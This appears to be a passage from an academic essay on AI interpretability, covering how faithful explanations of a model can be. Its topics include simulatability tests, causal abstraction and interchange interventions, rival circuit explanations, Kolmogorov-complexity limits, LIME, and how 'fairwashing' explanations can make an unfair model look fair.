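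The study with people used 50 questions, each with seven follow-up questions, and explanations by GPT-4. Reading the explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Other language models acting as judges also improved, by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one. The stronger judge gained less mainly because it already predicted well without help. Explanations that the model wrote after answering worked about as well as step-by-step reasoning it wrote before answering.

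These gains don't show that the explanations were faithful. If an explanation mentions how fast a cheetah runs, a reader can use that fact to predict the model's next answer even if the fact played no part in the first one. The fact may also help the reader find the correct answer, which is often the model's answer. Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong outputs to prevent this. Hong and Roth studied answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, which are several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

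Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models instead of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model, of the same design as the original, to predict the original's outputs from explanations. The paper justifies this with earlier findings that scores from this kind of test correlate with people's judgements of how useful an explanation is.

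But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. Hong and Roth's results suggest how that could happen. On one type of follow-up question, the stronger judge was right 62.7% of the time before seeing any explanation, and the weaker judge 40.5%. A model that resembles the original may be able to predict the original's answers from the question alone, or use clues in an explanation that no person would notice. Replacing the human participants with a model also changes h in the equation, so a good score shows that the replacement can understand the account, but not necessarily that people can.

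### When people lack the words

So far, the translations have used words that people already know, such as "red" or "low debt". A model may also rely on patterns that nobody has named. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts beyond what human players know inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. They tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, who studied positions that illustrated a concept, together with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards the grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions.

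Four players are too few to show how easily others could learn such concepts. Most explanation methods adjust the translation to suit the user, but this study changed how the users reasoned, which suggests another way to make the two sides of the equation agree. The players learned the concepts mainly through examples, so people may be able to learn a machine's concept before anyone has a good word for it.

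John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that understanding AI will require new words, some for human concepts that people want to teach machines and others for machine concepts that people need to learn. They showed that a new word can be used to teach a machine a human concept by training a language model on a word that let users control the length of its answers. Interpretability needs people to learn concepts from machines, and the grandmasters are better evidence that this is possible.

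A medical study shows how hard it can be to tell whether people lack a word for a concept or a test has failed to find the word. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of future disease in the internal representations of models that process abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a dense list of numbers into a much longer list in which only a few entries are nonzero at a time. Each entry is a candidate concept, and 397 of them were significantly associated with at least one disease diagnosed one to four years later.

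They then used a language model to name these concepts. The model compared 20 patients in whom a concept was strongly active with 20 in whom it was inactive or nearly so, and summed up the difference in one sentence. To test the sentence, the researchers gave the model 40 other patients in random order and asked it to pick out the half with the concept. They counted a concept as interpretable if at least 75% of the answers were right, where guessing would average 50%. Of the concepts from radiology reports, 88.6% passed, compared with 52.5% of those from scans.

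One failed concept, labeled I76, was associated with later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. Radiologists who looked at scans in which it was active saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Holland and colleagues say that radiologists could also identify a meaning for many of the other failed concepts from the images.

Radiologists therefore already had the words for I76. The automatic test had relied on the scans' written reports, which didn't consistently mention the finding. So the 52.5% is better understood as the share of imaging concepts that the language model could recover from reports than as the share that people can understand. But people looking for what a set of images has in common may find a different pattern from the one the model uses. A good check would be to give other radiologists the phrase "distended, fluid-filled bowel loops" and ask them to sort new scans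 by it.

Another concept, I87, may really lack a name. It was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases in the study, more than any other concept, and 52 of these associations remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. It often occurred in patients without a gallbladder, but that didn't explain the associations. The researchers covered parts of 15 patients' scans and traced the concept to the area around the liver, spleen, duodenum and nearby veins. They call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern" and suggest the model may have learned a sign of disease that medicine hasn't recognised.

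The wording of the 2022 definition allows "human-understandable language" to include language that people must first learn. Graziani and colleagues' standard for wide use rules out language that requires training in AI engineering, but not language that requires learning a new concept in one's own field. Excluding all learned language would exclude most medical language, since few patients could recognise a distended bowel loop on a scan.

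But there has to be some limit, or a network's parameters would count as a language people could learn, and every system would be interpretable again. A reasonable limit is that people must be able to learn the new term in the time they have, and then apply it correctly to new cases without asking the machine. The grandmasters came close to this standard, since they improved on positions they hadn't studied. How much time is reasonable depends on the audience. A radiologist might spend a week learning to recognise a new sign of disease, but the bank can't expect that of someone who wants to know why it refused them a loan. I87 doesn't meet the standard for either audience yet, because software can measure it in a new scan but nobody has settled what a person should look for.

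## What does it take to translate how a system works, and not only what it outputs?

Suppose two suppliers each offer the bank a system that approves applicants with at least two good marks. One, the adder, counts each good mark as 1 and each bad mark as 0. It adds the income and debt marks, then adds the history mark, and approves if the total is at least 2. The other, the pair checker, checks whether income and debt are both good, whether income and history are both good, and whether debt and history are both good. It approves if any of these checks succeeds, without counting the good marks.

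The adder and the pair checker make the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so we can't tell them apart by testing their outputs. The description "The system counts good marks and approves at two" correctly predicts every decision both systems make, but only the adder works that way.

The adder and the pair checker fail differently when a part breaks. If the part of the adder that holds the sum of income and debt gets stuck at 0, the total never exceeds 1 and the bank refuses every applicant. If the pair checker's result for income and debt gets stuck at "no", the bank wrongly refuses only applicants with a high income, low debt and a poor history.

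### Swapping parts between runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of how to check whether a network really follows a simple algorithm that people can understand. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory in a general form.

The analyst first writes the proposed algorithm as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Suppose the analyst thinks the bank's system stores the sum of the income and debt marks. The model then has the three marks, a variable P for that sum, and a decision, which is "approve" if P plus the history mark is at least 2. *Intervening* on a variable means replacing its rule with a chosen value and letting the rest of the calculation run as usual.

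The analyst then assigns each variable in the model its own group of parts in the real system, and specifies which states of those parts correspond to which values of the variable. Parts that correspond to nothing in the model can be left over. The model is an abstraction of the system if, for every intervention that the mapping covers,

translation of (system after intervention) = model after translated intervention

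This has the same form as inference equivariance, but it also covers what happens when somebody interferes with the inside of the system.

Researchers usually take the values for their interventions from real runs. In an *interchange intervention*, they run the system on a "source" input and record the state of one part. Then they run it on a "base" input, but replace that part's state with the recorded one. Here the base is an applicant with only a clean history, (0,0,1), and the source is an applicant with only a high income, (1,0,0).

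| Step | Hypothesis | Adder | Pair checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the base, (0,0,1) | P = 0, refuse | sum = 0, refuse | "income and debt both good" = 0, refuse |
| Run the source, (1,0,0), and record the part | P = 1 | sum = 1 | "income and debt both good" = 0 |
| Run the base with the recorded value | 1 + 1 = 2, **approve** | **approve** | **refuse** |

The hypothesis is right about the adder but wrong about the pair checker. The only part of the pair checker computed from income and debt alone is "both good", and its value is 0 for both applicants, so copying it changes nothing.

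A successful swap proves much less than a failed one. For example, if the source had been (1,1,0), both systems would have approved the base applicant, as the hypothesis predicts.

### Scoring a hypothesis

Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the share that come out as predicted. For a system with n possible inputs, the *interchange intervention accuracy* is

(1/n²) × the number of base–source pairs for which model and system give the same output after the swap

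*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this as a graded measure of faithfulness. When there are too many pairs to try them all, researchers estimate it from a random sample.

The loan system has 8 × 8 = 64 pairs. The adder matches the hypothesis on all of them, and the pair checker on 54, or 84%. The pair checker scores this high, even though the hypothesis is a false account of how it works, because many swaps shouldn't change the decision anyway. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early application of the method to language models, concentrated on pairs where the swap changes the output. The hypothesis predicts a changed decision for 24 of the 64 loan pairs, and the pair checker matches it on only 14 of those, or 58%.

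A swap can also put a system into a state that no input would produce, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines. Suppose an applicant's only fault is heavy debt, and the answer "income and debt are both good" is copied in from another applicant's run. The pair checker now holds yes for income and debt, yes for income and history, and no for debt and history. No real applicant could cause that combination, so the result may reveal little about how the system treats real people.

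### Information spread across neurons

So far each part has held one quantity, but a neural network usually mixes several quantities in the same neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons with the activations

n₁ = 2P + H and n₂ = P + 2H

where H is the history mark, and that it approves when n₁ + n₂ is at least 6. That is the same as requiring P + H to be at least 2. For the base applicant (0,0,1) the neurons hold 1 and 2, and for the source applicant (1,0,0) they hold 2 and 1. Copying the first neuron gives a total of 4, copying the second gives 2, and copying both gives 3. The network refuses every time, and it looks as if nothing in it stores P.

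But P equals (2n₁ − n₂)/3. If the analyst calculates P and H from the neurons, replaces only P, and converts the result back to neuron values, both neurons hold 3 and the network approves. *Distributed alignment search*, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), trains this kind of conversion, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it. The conversion is usually a rotation of the axes along which the analyst measures activations.

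Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that had to decide whether two pairs of objects stood in the same relation, "same" or "different". Psychologists had suggested the obvious algorithm of comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the two answers. Researchers could not match these steps to separate groups of neurons, but they could match them to separate dimensions of the network's activation space after rotating it.

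### Giving every part a meaning

Causal abstraction tests whether the parts of a model play the roles that an algorithm gives them. In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) quote the 2022 translation definition as one of several attempts at an overarching definition, which they find rather vague. To understand how a model works, they prefer to ask which of its parts have a meaning.

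They describe a model as a diagram in which wires stand for variables and boxes for processes, together with a calculation for each box. The link between diagram and calculations preserves structure, so joining two boxes corresponds to carrying out one calculation after the other. An interpretation then assigns human terms to the pieces. Its abstract side gives the meaning of a wire or box, and its concrete side gives the meaning of particular values. In the adder, one wire means "number of good marks among income and debt", and the value 1 on that wire means that exactly one of them is good.

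A list of the eight decisions would be a single box in such a diagram, with labels on its inputs and output and nothing inside. The adder and the pair checker would be two different diagrams. Tull and colleagues show what people can do with a labelled diagram that they can't do with a list:

- They can rule out influences by looking at the wiring. In the adder, the history mark can't affect the sum of the other two.
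- They can replace one box, such as "is the total at least 2?", and work out what the changed system would do.
- They can prove general facts from what they know about the boxes. If income and debt are both good, the adder's sum is 2, adding a mark can't reduce it, and so the bank approves whatever the applicant's history.

Explaining the pair checker requires a different proof of that last fact, one that shows that one pair is good and that one good pair is enough. Both proofs reach the same conclusion, but each explains only the system whose steps it follows.

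Few neural networks offer this much. In a typical network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so the wiring doesn't rule out any influence between them. The inner parts also come without meanings, so people have to label them, and the labels may be wrong. Tull and colleagues repeat a warning by Freiesleben and co-authors that a neuron may be active whenever some concept is present without playing the role that the concept plays in human thinking. Interchange interventions can check whether it plays that role, so the two approaches complement each other. They are also closely related mathematically. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many versions of causal abstraction are special cases of structure-preserving maps between models.

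### Does a network have only one mechanism?

The phrase "its working principles" suggests there is one correct account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

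They first started from the network, removing neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "both" or "neither", consistently with the neurons that fed into it. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

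Their list of 24 readings of one circuit in a similar network helps explain these numbers. One neuron in the circuit is most active when neither input is true, less active when one is, and least active when both are. A reader who has to treat the neuron as a yes-or-no gate can count it as on in the first two cases, so that it means "not both", or only in the first, so that it means "neither". Each meaning appears in 12 of the 24 readings.

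Some of this ambiguity comes from requiring yes-or-no gates. An account in which the neuron tracks how many inputs are true would keep all three levels instead of splitting them into yes and no. The 45,543 rival explanations also include near-duplicates. The first two on the list assign the same gates to all four inner neurons and differ only in the gate they assign to the output. So a person would probably recognise far fewer rival explanations, though certainly more than one.

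Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

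These networks are tiny, and their tasks are artificial. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines the same question in pre-trained language models from three families by testing every subset of the neuron groups that a typical demonstration would report. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The problem looks less severe than in the XOR networks, but it remains.

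The choice of test can also decide which circuit a researcher finds. One test starts with an applicant who has three good marks and replaces one of the pair checker's answers with the answer for an applicant who has none. The bank still approves because of the other two pairs, so none of the pairs seems to matter. The other test starts with the applicant who has no good marks and copies in one answer from the applicant who has three. The bank approves whichever answer is copied, so every pair seems to matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this pattern for parallel circuits in general. For circuits whose parts must all work together, the results of the two tests are reversed.

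Méloux and colleagues consider whether the lack of a single explanation is a problem. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works, much as a mathematician can use either coding of numbers as sets. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since a very different one may need only one more neuron. But some people need to know which explanation is true. For example, a company that owes a customer an explanation under EU law can't just choose whichever of several incompatible explanations sounds best.

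### When the mapping does the work

The number of explanations that fit depends heavily on how freely the analyst may define the mapping. Suppose the pair checker also keeps a log of each applicant's three marks, which no other part of the system reads. An analyst could describe the system's internal state by listing the logged marks and whether each pair's stored answer agrees with them. This description loses no information, because anyone can recover the original state from it.

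The analyst now repeats the swap that the pair checker failed. They copy the logged income and debt marks from (1,0,0) into the run for (0,0,1) and leave the notes unchanged, so every answer still "agrees". Converting back gives a log of 1, 0, 1 and the answer "income and history are both good", because that answer agrees with the new log. The bank approves. Although the pair checker still never adds anything, all 64 swaps now come out as the hypothesis predicts, with P read off the log, because the conversion itself computes the new answers.

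Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted mappings this kind of trick works very generally. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
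- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second assumption has the same effect as the log. If every input leaves a distinct trace, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and set the activations so that the network does the same. This doesn't work on the ordinary pair checker, because the four kinds of applicant with fewer than two good marks all leave the same three answers. Real networks usually keep enough detail to distinguish their inputs.

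The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of small open language models, sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They first tested an algorithm that works out the order in which the names appear and then picks a name. With flexible mappings, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models with random parameters. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. With mappings limited to rotations and similar linear conversions, the match improved roughly in step with the model's ability during training.

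The flexible mappings showed signs of having memorised their examples. When the researchers tested one on sentences with new names, it mostly failed. They acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or use it on new inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply on this point. They accept the theorem, and even that a network "implements" every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network, because a good explanation should predict what the system will do in cases nobody has tried. If a child really solves the same-or-different task by comparing two comparisons, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows instead of faces. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables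 located with linear mappings helped to predict how a model would handle new versions of a task.

This reply works well for open-ended tasks but not for the loan system, which has only eight kinds of applicant and so no new cases. A better test there is to delete the log. The pair checker would still decide exactly as before, so the log's contents are not part of how it decides.

Allowing only linear mappings doesn't avoid the problem, though many researchers had hoped it would. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Somebody adds a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, and connects its output to nothing. A linear mapping can combine this neuron with the direction that controls "is" and "are". Swapping values along the combined direction then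 makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by the subject's gender. The researchers call the result a *parasite feature*, and they found one for this nonsensical rule in a real model without the added neuron.

A more worrying case involved addition, where the hypothesis was plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If a language model does the same, copying "no carry" from the sum 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. With a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, such swaps worked well in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. But removing the two dimensions the mapping relied on reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. With a similar mapping, swapping the "carry" could even change answers by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition would do. The removal test isn't conclusive,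 since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but together these results make it unlikely that the mapping captured the model's own carrying step.

### What has to be fixed in advance

An account of a system's working principles is well defined only once several choices are fixed, and the translation definition specifies none of them. The most basic choice is the vocabulary, including its level of detail. If an account of the XOR network may use only yes-or-no gates, the graded neuron has two meanings, but if it may use counts, one meaning is enough.

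The analyst must also specify which mappings are allowed. In the loan example, requiring each variable to correspond to one stored value, copied unchanged, is enough to distinguish the adder from the pair checker, with or without the log. That rule is usually too strict for neural networks, and nobody has yet justified a looser one that excludes every parasite. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable. Someone who needs to know the location, for example to repair a fault, must include it in the claim.

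Finally, the analyst should choose the inputs, the swaps and the passing score before looking for a match, and keep some inputs back for a later test. If the analyst claims that the system depends on a part, they should then test what happens when that part is removed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should also state the assumptions behind their method. Researchers who swap activations, for instance, usually assume that they have found every causal pathway and that the swap doesn't activate a normally dormant one.

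Several accounts may still pass after all this, as they did in the XOR networks, where the rules were fixed. The analyst can then truthfully report what those accounts have in common. If in all of them the system combines income and debt before it uses history, that is a finding about its working principles, even if the accounts differ on whether it adds the two marks or compares them.

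## Can a translation be simpler than the system and still lose nothing?

People need short accounts, but shortening an account can make it false for some inputs. Rudin, who uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model, thinks this always happens with black boxes. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original.

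Suppose the bank's computer looks up each applicant in the eight-row table. An analyst notices that every approved row has at least two good marks. The rule "Approve at two good marks or more" is shorter than the table and matches it on every row, so a simpler account can have perfect fidelity. The rule still doesn't describe how the computer works, since the computer looks up rows and doesn't count marks. Rudin could answer that a system with such an explanation was interpretable all along, and that the bank should replace the table with the rule. That is good advice, but Rudin would then be conceding that perfect explanations can exist and claiming only that they make the black box unnecessary. Even if the bank replaced the system, such an explanation would still be useful to an auditor who has to explain last year's decisions.

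Rudin also argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong a tenth of the time, and people can't trust either the explanation or the model. This is convincing when nobody knows where the errors are. But the income rule is wrong only for applicants whose debt and history marks agree with each other and not with income. Anyone who knows this can rely on the rule for everyone else. They can also correct it to "Follow income, unless debt and history agree, in which case follow them," which is right for all eight kinds of applicant.

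### Why two of the three marks are not enough

A rule that ignores the history mark must treat two applicants the same if they differ only in history. The table shows what is lost by treating them the same.

| Income | Debt | System, clean history | System, poor history | Most decisions a rule without history can get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | approve | approve | 2 of 2 |
| good | bad | approve | refuse | 1 of 2 |
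| bad | good | approve | refuse | 1 of 2 |
| bad | bad | refuse | refuse | 2 of 2 |

The total is 6 of 8, or 75%. The same argument works for a rule that ignores income or debt, because the system treats all three marks alike. The income rule already scores 75%, so reading a second mark doesn't improve accuracy. A longer rule about the same two marks wouldn't help either, because the loss comes from ignoring the third.

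### Most functions have no short description

The bank's rule is short because the decisions in its table depend only on the number of good marks. With three marks, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables, and only 16 of them have this pattern. With ten marks, a table has 1,024 rows, and only 2,048 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables have it.

Other tables have other patterns, but there aren't enough short descriptions for every table. Listing 1,024 decisions takes 1,024 bits (zeros and ones), so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ strings of bits are more than ten bits shorter than such a list, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

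Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this kind of reasoning into a theorem about explanations. It uses *Kolmogorov complexity*: K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function f. Let f be the AI system and g the explanation. The theorem states that if

K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof is short. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

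The theorem assumes that an explanation is a function with the same inputs and outputs as the system, and that simplicity means having a short program. Both assumptions can fail. "Applicants with high income and low debt get approved" can be a true explanation even though it gives no output for most applicants. And a short program can be very hard to follow. If a bank approved applicants whenever the digit of π at the position given by their account number was even, the rule would fit in one sentence, but hardly anyone could use it to predict a decision.

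### Does the theorem apply to trained networks?

The theorem applies to every computable function, but it compares the explanation with the shortest program for the system's function, not with the system's file. The eight-row table and the two-mark rule compute the same function, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity, as would a million-parameter network that had learned to make the same decisions. A huge network can therefore have a short, exact explanation of its outputs.

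Rao has a stronger result for random functions. If someone fills in a large table by tossing coins, almost certainly every much shorter account is wrong on at least a quarter of the rows. Rao states this for accounts almost as long as the table, but the proof covers only accounts up to about 18% of the table's length. The wider claim is false, because an account that lists 60% of the rows and guesses "refuse" for the rest would be wrong on only about 20% of the whole table.

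Trained networks are not random functions. A network with a million 32-bit parameters that sorts ten-by-ten black-and-white pictures into two classes takes up 32 million bits, while a table of its answers would have about 10³⁰ rows. The network is therefore already an enormous compression of the table. If it does well on new pictures, it must also have learned some pattern.

That doesn't mean there is an account short enough for a person to follow. No general method can calculate K, so we can't use the theorem to find out which networks have a one-page description. An exact account of a system that has memorised arbitrary facts must be long enough to encode those facts. For example, a model that can recite a million unrelated people's birthdays has no exact account much shorter than a megabyte, because each birthday takes about 8.5 bits.

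Rao concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error together. But for yes-or-no decisions, the theorem guarantees only that the explanation will be wrong for at least one input. One error among 10³⁰ pictures would be negligible for most purposes, so the conclusion follows only if "negligible" means zero. Rao also assumes that regulators want an account of the whole system, which the Court of Justice did not require in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

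When a system's output changes gradually with its inputs, a longer account of the system can be more accurate. One way to write such an account is to divide the range of each input into equal steps, which cuts the space of possible inputs into boxes, and give one output for each box. Halving the largest error requires halving the steps, which multiplies the number of boxes by 8 with three inputs and by more than a million with 20. A cleverer account may be much shorter. Fewer boxes are also needed if real cases fill only a small part of the space. Rao gives the example of data with 1,000 measurements that vary in only about ten ways, where the number of boxes grows as it would with ten inputs.

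### Scoring an account by what it proves

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measured what short accounts lose. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers then tried to prove each network accurate with as few calculations as possible.

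The simplest proof runs all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, and counts the right answers, which requires no understanding of the network. The shorter proofs use an account of how the networks work, in which larger numbers get more attention and the networks copy the numbers they attend to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. Where the account leaves something out, the prover has to assume that the missing part does as much damage as it could.

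| Proof | Calculations per network | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's overall structure to check far fewer inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of how the network works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 70.2% is the share of right answers that the prover can guarantee from the short account. It doesn't mean that the networks fail on the other three inputs in ten. If "validity" means performance, the figure is a precise measure of how much of it the translation preserves. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

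Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length, based on the same simplification, across different networks. The guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that the simplification described more accurately. So a short proof with a strong guarantee is evidence that the account behind it is faithful.

The main obstacle was noise. Every part of a real network differs a little from the simplified account, and a prover who doesn't know how these differences combine has to assume the worst. In one case the assumed error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, some accounts will be very nearly right but have no short proof. The networks in this study had one layer and a toy task, and the problem could be worse in larger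 ones.

### Choosing how much to lose

Most explanation methods don't aim for exactness. LIME, which raised students' accuracy on income records in Hase and Bansal's experiment, openly trades accuracy for simplicity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of a single case x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

with

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

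The symbols have these meanings:

- f is the model, and G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums, from which the method picks the explanation g.
- z is an altered version of x, and z′ describes it in terms people can read, such as which words a text contains. The sum runs over many such versions.
- πₓ(z) is a weight that gets smaller as z becomes less similar to x.
- L is the local misfit, which is large when the model and the explanation give different outputs for cases close to x.
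- Ω(g) is the explanation's complexity, for example the number of features it uses.

Suppose a loan applicant has three good marks, and we count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. We give all eight combinations of marks the same weight to keep the arithmetic simple, although LIME would give more to those most like the applicant's. The best weighted sums then have the following misfits.

| Marks the explanation may use | Misfit L | Decisions it gets right |
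|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 50% |
| one | 1.5 | 75% |
| two | 1.0 | 75% |
| three | 0.5 | 100% |

Each extra mark reduces the misfit by 0.5. If Ω adds less than 0.5 for each mark, the best explanation uses all three, and if it adds more, the best explanation uses none. The data don't determine how heavily to penalize complexity, so whoever sets Ω decides how much the explanation loses. Ribeiro and colleagues instead set a maximum number of features in their experiments, which is the same kind of choice.

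An explanation that fits the model poorly can still be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A few words with rough weights were enough to show that the classifier would probably fail on messages from other sources.

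Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They also point out that the choice of vocabulary can make an explanation less faithful. For example, if a model labels brown-tinted photographs "retro", no list of important patches in the picture can explain why. They suggest estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the user the estimate.

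### Convincing explanations and true ones

Users can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by how good it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the explanation reflects the model's reasoning and act on it.

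An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary examples, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting never reflects how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to keep human judgements of quality out of tests of faithfulness. They apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be interpretable by design, because researchers have to check that claim too.

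Like Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg think that explanations of complex models will always be wrong somewhere, because an approximation loses information. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", and consider it unproductive to keep finding counterexamples that show one method after another to be unfaithful. Unlike Rudin, they conclude that researchers should instead measure degrees of faithfulness, separately for different tasks or kinds of input. The income rule shows why separate measurements matter, since a single figure for all applicants doesn't reveal where the rule is wrong.

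### How to make an unfair model look fair

An explanation can score well on average fidelity and still be designed to deceive. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could explain an unfair model with rules that look fair, a risk Graziani and colleagues also mention. *Fairwashing* measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a certain prediction. For example, if a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness is 0.13.

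Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

This resembles LIME's objective, which penalizes misfit and complexity (λ), but it also penalizes looking unfair (β). The researchers tried it on models trained on two well-known datasets. One contained 1994 US census records, used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other contained records of offenders in Florida, used to predict who would reoffend. From the rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, they picked the one with the highest fidelity.

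| Records | Groups compared | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rules | Fidelity of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | men and women | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida offenders | racial groups | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An account with 90.8% fidelity can completely hide a gap of 13 percentage points. Suppose half the people are women and the model favours men by that much. An account that misreports the decisions for 13% of the women can make the gap disappear while being wrong about only 6.5% of all the people.

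Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. The model predicted that 2,634 women in the census group were low earners and treated the cases most similar to theirs unequally by sex. With β at 0.9, LaundryML could explain each woman's result with a list of rules that gave her the same prediction but treated the similar cases with no measured unfairness.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations also work for people outside the group they were made for, and even for other models. They expect fairwashing to be hard to detect in practice. To measure the risk, they propose checking how much unfairness varies among all the high-fidelity explanations. If some look fair and others very unfair, fidelity alone can't show which to believe.

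### Can a false account give understanding?

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher thinks the best defence of explanations that lose something is their similarity to the idealised models scientists use all the time. Critics dismiss post-hoc explanations as mere rationalizations because the explanatory model works quite differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher replies that idealised models also misrepresent what they describe and still help people understand it. On this view, an explanation needs neither perfect fidelity nor the same algorithm as the original.

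The ideal gas law is a standard example. It relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if the gas particles never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes one influential view, that the law succeeds because it distorts only things that make no difference to what it explains. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms for the interactions and seeing how little the result changes. At high pressure the interactions matter, and physicists use other laws.

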